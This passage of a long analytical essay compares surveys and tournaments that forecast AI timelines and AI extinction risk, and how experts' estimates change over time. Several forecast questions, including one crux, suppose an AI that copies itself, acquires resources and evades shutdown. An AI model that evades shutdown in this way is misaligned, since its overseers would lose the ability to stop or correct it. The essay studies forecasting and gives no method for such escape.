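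The questions about particular jobs are a better candidate explanation, because respondents may still have a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reach "all occupations". People asked about "every task" may picture typical tasks instead, although a single hard-to-automate task would delay HLMI just as much. Respondents don't have to notice the conflict because each answers only one of the two questions. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents about full automation without first asking about particular jobs.

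Other forecasts from the same period are closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years from 2023. They also list forecasts of general or transformative AI that other groups and individuals made between 2021 and 2023, with median years from 2039 to 2060. These results don't show that HLMI is the better question, because the projection covers one research area at a time and the other forecasters may share whatever habit of thought makes "every task" sound easier than "every job".

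Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation. His main reason for pooling the two is that if people will remember a single number, it should reflect both questions. But the pooled date of 2073 mixes two sets of answers that contradict each other, and it may describe hardly anyone's view. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

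### The narrow milestones

AI Impacts also asks when AI will manage specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 identically worded tasks and later for the other 11. The average change was one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but most of the tasks were already expected too soon for their dates to move that far. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks on that year's list at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years.

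Among the milestones expected relatively soon, the forecasts for writing a New York Times bestseller and translating a newly discovered language moved earlier by the most. Working as a retail salesperson, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing simple Python code from a specification came next. Nearly all of these depend on language or code, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just impressed people. Among the more distant milestones, full automation of labor moved most, by 48 years. The job of AI researcher, which is the respondents' own work, came second, so its date moved by less than that but by more than the 13 years for HLMI.

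Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, forecast dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare and earlier for only three, although the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Part of the reason may be that some of the 2016 dates had already passed. A researcher who in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2022, and who in 2022 doesn't think it is, has to give a later date, however impressed they are by progress elsewhere. In 2016, only the boldest respondents gave central estimates for HLMI early enough to pass in this way.

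### Forecasts revised continuously

The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Estimates that forecasters can revise at any time are more current, but they are not consistent.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and update them. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. But the median for a lesser milestone, which Metaculus calls "weakly general AI", moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, from April 2027 to August 2028.

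Much of this delay could come from the passage of time alone. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If forecasters thought the milestone equally likely to arrive in any month, and nothing changed their minds, the median in July 2026 would still be 20 months away, in March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months of delay. The other five suggest that forecasters became slightly less optimistic, or that the mix of people forecasting shifted slightly toward less optimistic ones. No single reason is on record, because the median combines forecasts from many people, who each have their own reasons.

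The details of the question may have contributed, because Metaculus asks when a single system will have passed a fixed list of tests and somebody will have announced the result. The forecast date can move later because nobody has run the tests, even if a system could pass them.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts in the opposite direction. Both are at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, and both brought forward their medians for an "automated coder", roughly an AI system able to take over all of an AI company's programming. Their forecasts concern a different event from the one on Metaculus, so the two sets of revisions don't contradict each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions are also easier to interpret in one respect, because new people joining the sample can't have caused them.

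Kokotajlo went further that autumn, writing that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. The "after all" suggests that he had for a time expected it later. He was describing what seems likely without giving a probability, so the statement can't be compared directly with his earlier medians.

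According to the magazine, the most influential new evidence behind such warnings is a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

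If AI is already doubling the pace of AI research, forecasters have good reason to expect the next milestones sooner. But Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so forecasters outside the company can't check the figure and have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it. Mother Jones also quoted people who are among the most alarmed in the field. The magazine reports that even within the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

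## Studies that asked the same people twice

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish forecasts under their own names, so anyone can see when one of them changes his mind. Surveys rarely show when a respondent has changed their mind, because few researchers have asked the same people about advanced AI more than once.

Re-interviews matter because revisions can cancel out. If person *i* changes their estimate by *dᵢ*, the group's mean changes by the average of all the *dᵢ*, with rises counted as positive and falls as negative. The average size of an individual revision ignores the signs, so it is always at least as large:

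(1/*n*) Σ |*dᵢ*| ≥ | (1/*n*) Σ *dᵢ* |

The size of the change in a group's mean equals the average size of the individual changes only when no two people move in opposite directions. If half of the group raise their estimates by 10 points and the other half lower theirs by 10, everyone has changed their mind but the mean stays the same.

### The 2016 respondents, three years later

In late 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey. To their knowledge, nobody had asked the same people for AI forecasts twice before. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave an HLMI forecast that the team could match to the same person's 2016 forecast. The team also surveyed a new sample of researchers from NeurIPS and ICML.

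The 49 repeat respondents answered the HLMI question in its 2016 wording. The new sample forecast an easier milestone, machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own surveys because of changes like this, but the 49 respondents' HLMI forecasts are not affected.

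| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Same 49 people: 50% chance of HLMI by | 2062 | 2076 |
| Same 49 people: chance of HLMI by 2050 | 31% | 18% |
| Separate samples: 50% chance by | 2058 | 2060 |
| Separate samples: chance by 2050 | 38% | 34% |

(The 2016 date is 2058 here instead of AI Impacts' 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual curves differently. They took the median shape and the median scale of everyone's gamma curves, where AI Impacts averages the curves themselves.)

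The separate samples alone suggest that opinion did not change over three years, but the people who answered twice moved their date 14 years later. So few people answered twice that this shift could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The unchanged date in the separate samples is also uncertain, because the new respondents were asked about an easier milestone, which should have an earlier date. They might well have given a date later than 2060 if they had seen the 2016 wording.

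The delay also depends heavily on the 22 people who had the fixed-years framing. Their median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, even though the 40-year period ended three years later in the second survey. The other 27 had the fixed-probabilities framing. Their median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which made the date slightly earlier, 2059 instead of 2063. When Zhang and colleagues tested the framings separately, they found a detectable change only among the 22.

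The people who replied a second time were not quite typical of the 2016 respondents. Only 14% of them had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. This may be why the 49 already gave a later date than the full sample in 2016, but it doesn't explain why they then moved further away.

### How much each person moved

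Zhang and colleagues report means and medians for the re-contacted group's HLMI forecasts, but not each person's revisions. Among the 27 people with the fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI hardly changed, from 97 years to 100, while the mean fell from about 11,300 years to about 600. At least one person must therefore have brought their date forward by more than 10,000 years. Some people probably attach very little meaning to the exact number they write for the distant future, so a revision this large is unlikely to reflect a considered change of view about AI.

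The outcome question gives a better idea of the usual spread. Sixty-eight people answered it in both years. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's five probabilities into one score, which runs from +2 for someone certain of an "extremely good" outcome to −2 for someone certain of an "extremely bad" one. The mean score was 0.48 in 2016 and fell by only 0.006, with a standard error of 0.092. When the same people answer twice, the standard error of the change is the standard deviation of their individual revisions divided by √*n*, so

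standard deviation of revisions ≈ 0.092 × √68 ≈ 0.76

By the same calculation, these 68 people's scores in 2016 had a standard deviation of 0.71, so people's second answers differed from their own first answers by about as much as the first answers differed from the group's average. To change a score by 0.76, someone would have to move 19 percentage points from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", or the reverse. The mean barely changed because moves in the two directions cancelled out.

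If the scores were about equally spread out in 2019, each person's two answers correlated at only about 0.4. A correlation this low weakens a panel's advantage in detecting change, but the variance of the estimated change is only about three fifths of what two separate samples of the same size would give. These 68 people therefore measure change roughly as precisely as two separate samples of 120 people each.

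Some of the individual movement is probably noise. A person who has to divide 100% among five outcomes of an imagined technology may well answer differently a week later without having learned anything. To measure this noise, the team would have had to ask again after a week as well as after three years. The score also combines all five outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the 68 changed their estimates of "extremely bad".

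The forecasts for narrower milestones are harder to compare because the wording of the question changed. In 2016 respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, and in 2019 they estimated when somebody would have achieved it and made the result public, which can only be later. A member of the team said in a comment on the forum post *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that the re-contacted group got exactly the same questions as in 2016, including those about milestones, but the paper describes the change. The new wording alone may explain why the group's milestone dates were later.

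The researchers in the new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the new wording described an event that was harder to reach. The date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Their HLMI date did not move earlier, and Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how soon a person expected the milestones and how soon that person expected HLMI. Researchers apparently don't base their HLMI date on nearer achievements, which would help explain how it can stay the same while AI reaches those achievements early.

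### Experts who saw each other's answers

The 2016 respondents had plenty of AI news in the three years between their answers, but no particular reason to know what the others had written. In a Delphi study, each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The organizers then share everyone's answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer the same questions again. Anonymity is meant to let people respond to an argument without deferring to whoever made it.

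Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three survey rounds in September, October and November 2025. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons, and for most questions each expert rated only the risks they knew about. To rate a risk's severity, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

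If organizations and governments take no further measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. These numbers are not comparable with the 5% and 10% from AI Impacts, because an event that costs $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here but is far less severe than extinction.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so we can't tell from the published results whether the experts converged. They do report agreement in the final ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk, which used a five-point scale. They count a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts are within one point of the median and enough of them choose the median itself (more than 60% according to the main text, more than 50% according to the supplement). By this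 standard, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that difference comes from the standard. "Extremely vulnerable" is the top of the scale, so a median there means that at least half the experts chose it, whereas fewer than half may have chosen a median in the middle of the scale. The experts may also have agreed just as much in September, so their agreement in November doesn't show that their views converged.

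The experts' written comments show that some responded to each other. One rated the companies that deploy AI as primarily responsible for polluting the information ecosystem, and explained that "expert input clarified" where the problem arises. Another raised their rating of regulators' responsibility "after further reflection". A third kept their rating after seeing that most people disagreed, and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

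The data are public, so anyone can calculate how answers moved between rounds, but the results would need careful interpretation. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made it impossible to tell someone who skipped a question from someone who reconsidered it and kept their view. Also, if the 58 people who didn't finish held unusually extreme views, the answers would become less spread out even if nobody changed a rating.

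It would also be hard to tell the effect of other people's answers from the effect of the news. Two months is a short time for a five-year forecast, so feedback is the likelier cause of most changes, but the experts did not stop reading about AI in between. A control group would settle it. If the organizers had asked some experts to answer again without showing them anything, then

effect of feedback = change with feedback − change without feedback

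because both groups would have lived through the same two months. Saeri and colleagues showed the feedback to everyone.

### An audience before and after a talk

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe two surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so news can't explain any change in the answers. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

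About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who took both surveys. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
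|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All (including one person with none) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

People who already knew the arguments changed their answers least, as we would expect if the talk worked by telling people something new. The fall among experts comes from only two people, who described themselves as experts.

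The audience was self-selected, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field. Its starting mean was about three times the 16.2% that AI Impacts found among researchers in 2023. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change an interested audience's estimates, at least briefly. Some of the change may have come from politeness or social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. There was also no comparison group that heard a different speaker.

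The ranges would also have hidden a move from 5% to 10%, the change that matters most in the AI Impacts surveys, because an attendee who made it would have ticked "5–20%" both times.

### Individual and group revisions compared

At Harvard, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean rose by 6.4 points, which is about 570 points across all 89 people. The midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges are 10 to 20 points apart, so the six who moved down lost at least 60 points between them, and the 29 who moved up must have gained at least 630. That is an average of nearly 22 points each, more than three times the rise in the mean. Moving up one range adds at most 20 points, so some people must have moved up two ranges or more.

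The median rose from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%, although most people hadn't changed their answer. A median can move much further than the average person's answer, though never further than the answer that moved most. Among the 2016 respondents, by contrast, the group average on the outcome question barely changed, even though individual scores changed a great deal.

Individual changes cancelled out far more among the researchers than in the Harvard audience. If the moves up and down at Harvard were about the same size, roughly two thirds of the total movement remained in the mean. Among the 68 researchers who answered the outcome question twice, about 1% remained, assuming their revisions roughly followed a bell curve. The Harvard audience had all just heard the same argument. The researchers had spent three years reading different papers and working on different problems, and any random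 variation in their answers also cancelled out.

When a group's average has changed little between surveys, it is therefore reasonable to expect a similarly small change next time, unless something pushes everyone in the same direction. But a small change in the average is weak evidence of how firmly any one expert holds an estimate.

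## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-ups

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute offered experts and superforecasters prize money to change each other's minds about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts worked on AI. Others studied subjects such as biology or existential risk in general.

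Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. After that, the institute merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They didn't have to agree with their group, so they could resubmit their original forecasts.

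Forecasters can easily be rewarded for accuracy when a question resolves within a few years, but not for predicting extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. For distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. It also rewarded written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Reciprocal scoring encourages forecasters to learn what the other side believes, but they can predict those beliefs well without sharing them.

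### How far apart they ended

| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |

These medians are from the end of the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had "materially moved the other's views". The median AI expert still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The gap is 2.1 in log-odds, nearly three times the rise from 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts surveys.

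Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions that would not resolve for decades, because a wrong answer could not embarrass them soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

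That evidence also fits a more charitable explanation. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable will give extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. People also commonly overestimate how many others share their views, including views they hold for good reasons.

Others blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote that his team commented less and less as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted he was unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI.

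### Two months on AI alone

The institute designed its next study partly to test these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

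The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In writing and in one-to-one video calls, they debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. By the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well.

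| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't move in a clear direction as a group. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The groups were also small, and an experiment by the institute suggests that estimates of probabilities this low depend heavily on how the question is worded.

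The concerned group moved more consistently, with six lowering their estimates and nobody raising theirs. But GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. One of them halved an estimate of 60% and attributed part of the change to this shift in opinion. Only one of the six clearly cited a new consideration about the risk itself, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. So even the modest convergence in the table was probably due more to recent events than to the skeptics' arguments.

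The result weakens Alexander's objection considerably. These participants had time, moderators and a single subject, and they still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. The result doesn't rule out a deeper misunderstanding, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misread them.

### What would change their minds

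Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these had to resolve by 2030. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each one, each person estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

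A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely to go either way. Suppose someone's estimate of catastrophe is *p*, the event has probability *c*, and their estimate would become *p*₁ if the event happened and *p*₀ if it didn't. The uncertainty in any probability *q* can be written as

*h*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. The share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove is then

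1 − [ *c* *h*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) *h*(*p*₀) ] / *h*(*p*)

In one of the study's examples, a person sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI did this and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of their uncertainty. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues used the question that was most informative for each participant, the median reduction in uncertainty was about 5% for the concerned and 10% for the skeptics.

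The table gives the groups' median answers on four of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
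| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 10% | 20% | 23.8% |

The METR question was expected to reduce disagreement between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the reduction by pairing every skeptic with every concerned participant and taking the pair with the median effect. That pair's initial estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%, and they could expect the answer to reduce their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

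Most of that expected agreement comes from the case in which METR does not find the dangerous abilities, which would lower the concerned member's estimate to 19.4%. If METR did find them, that estimate would rise to 30.5% while the skeptic's barely changed, leaving the pair further apart than before. Across the whole group, such a finding would make skeptics much more worried, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought the finding very unlikely.

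For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If superforecasters as a group were still below 5% in 2030, the median skeptic would lower their estimate to 0.02%. The skeptics would treat an unchanged median among their peers as evidence that AI is less dangerous than they had thought. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people trust their peers to have noticed any important new evidence, though conformity could produce the same answers. Either way, if every superforecaster is waiting for the others to change their estimates, the median can stay the same for reasons that have little to do with AI. It then deserves less weight than the median of the same number of independent judgments.

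A change of mind among the five alignment researchers in the third row would push the groups apart, the opposite of the METR question's effect. One of the five is Nate Soares, who spoke at the Harvard event. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about these researchers would ignore such a change entirely.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the median skeptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave similar chances (30% for the skeptics, 40% for the concerned group) to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. The concerned group put nearly all of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole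 period. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

### Wrong about capabilities

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, including several about AI. The institute published the results that September in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a reading comprehension test on long texts.

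| Outcome by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better than either group had expected on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The superforecasters had predicted that AI would first win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

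These results favor the experts' view of AI progress. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same general improvement in AI models, so the right figure is probably much closer to the 2 or 4 to 1 that a single result would give.

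Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate because they expected rapid progress. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

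The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their long-run risk estimates, and the correlations were all close to zero. But the accuracy score mixed AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so a participant who foresaw the progress in language models but misjudged the price of hydrogen could come out as average. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the people who were right about AI were more worried about it.

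### Whether the surprise changed their risk estimates

No published measurement shows whether the tournament's participants have changed their estimates of AI risk since these results came in. The 2025 report scored the 2022 forecasts but did not collect new ones. The adversarial collaboration comes closest to a second measurement, but it covered only 11 of the 169 participants, chosen because their estimates were low. It also measured estimates of a broader event than extinction, and it ended two years before the Olympiad result.

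The skeptics have not necessarily become more worried. In 2023 they said that AI solving novel mathematics problems would barely affect their estimate, as the last row of the crux table shows, and they gave similar answers about AI writing code. Many of their reasons for doubting extinction, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of evidence that AI would try to, do not depend on test scores. A skeptic with those views who left their estimate at 0.1% after the Olympiad would at least be consistent.

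Other skeptics argued that dangerous AI would come too late to cause extinction by 2100, and one said his view would be substantially different for the centuries after that. Faster progress gives these skeptics a reason to raise their estimates for this century. The median skeptic gave the set of very bad outcomes a 7.6% chance before 2100 and another 12% in the following century. If the surprises of 2025 persuaded that person to move a quarter of the later risk into this century, the earlier figure would rise to 10.6%, even if they thought AI was no more dangerous overall.

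The participants also forecast how the tournament's superforecasters would revise their estimates. The median skeptic gave a 5% chance that, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, while the median concerned participant gave a 30% chance. The institute will have to ask the superforecasters again to find out who was right.

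## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts it can return to as AI advances. Members answer five or six forecasting questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

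### Who is on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey.

| Group | People | Where the institute mainly looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, researchers on the economics of AI |
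| AI policy experts | 119 | Think tanks and research institutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company |
| General public | about 1,400 | Engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies |

LEAP directly invites staff of the leading AI companies, who are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys. Of its 76 industry experts, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. More than half of the full panel are economists or policy researchers, few of whom would be invited to an AI Impacts survey. A LEAP median and an AI Impacts median therefore describe different groups, even where the questions are similar.

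LEAP also has a nonresponse problem. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists joined. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and takes AI risk unusually seriously, made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of the respondents. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 18% of the invited experts and 8% of the respondents.

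Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting the answers so that the sample resembles the invitation list on these and several other traits. The weighting barely changed the results, which is more reassuring than the 2023 AI Impacts check because ties to effective altruism probably predict fairly well how worried someone is.

### What the panel can show

The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. Even so, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. The number fell by only 4% from the second to the third, so most of those who left early probably tried one survey and decided not to continue.

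For many quantities, panelists give a central forecast as well as a lower and an upper one, which they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below or exceeding. Murphy and colleagues use these to separate two sources of variation:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across the first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation among experts and disagreement between them for 51%. If a median stays the same, researchers can use this calculation to check whether the experts have become more certain or moved closer together.

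Following the same people has a drawback. The institute publishes its results, so panelists can see the group's earlier forecasts before they answer a question again, and those forecasts may influence their second answers.

### The first repeated question

In the summer of 2025 the institute asked panelists how much impact AI would have on society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the Richter scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% probability among Levels 5 through 10.

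The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table gives the average probabilities from everyone who answered in each wave. Some entries are sums or differences of published figures.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Level 7 or lower | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
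|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

These figures could change because different people answered, so it helps to look at the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, roughly two thirds or more of those who answered the first. For each person, the institute calculated an expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results.

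| Same people, average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups raised their forecasts for 2040, although AI had nine months less to reach any given level by then. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels.

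Individual answers moved in both directions. Of the people who answered twice, 15% rose by more than one level, 11% fell by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. If the revisions roughly followed a bell curve, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 must have been experts, since the panel has only about 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the experts' average revision is then at most about

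0.9 / √204 ≈ 0.06

The average rise of 0.20 is more than three times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

On the same assumption, a little over a quarter of the experts' individual movement remained in the group average after opposing revisions cancelled out. Among the researchers who answered the AI Impacts outcome question in 2016 and 2019, only about 1% remained. The LEAP experts' revisions tended more in the same direction, perhaps because they had all seen the same nine months of unusually prominent AI news.

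Seeing the published results may also have caused some of the movement. Of the experts who answered twice, 38% gave Level 8 their highest probability in 2025 and 53% did in 2026. Level 8 was also the experts' most common choice in the results the institute published between those two answers. But experts moving toward their own group's published average would not have raised that average, so something else must have pushed it up. The explanation works better for the superforecasters, who ended at 7.89, almost exactly where the experts had started. Deferring to the experts could account for their entire rise.

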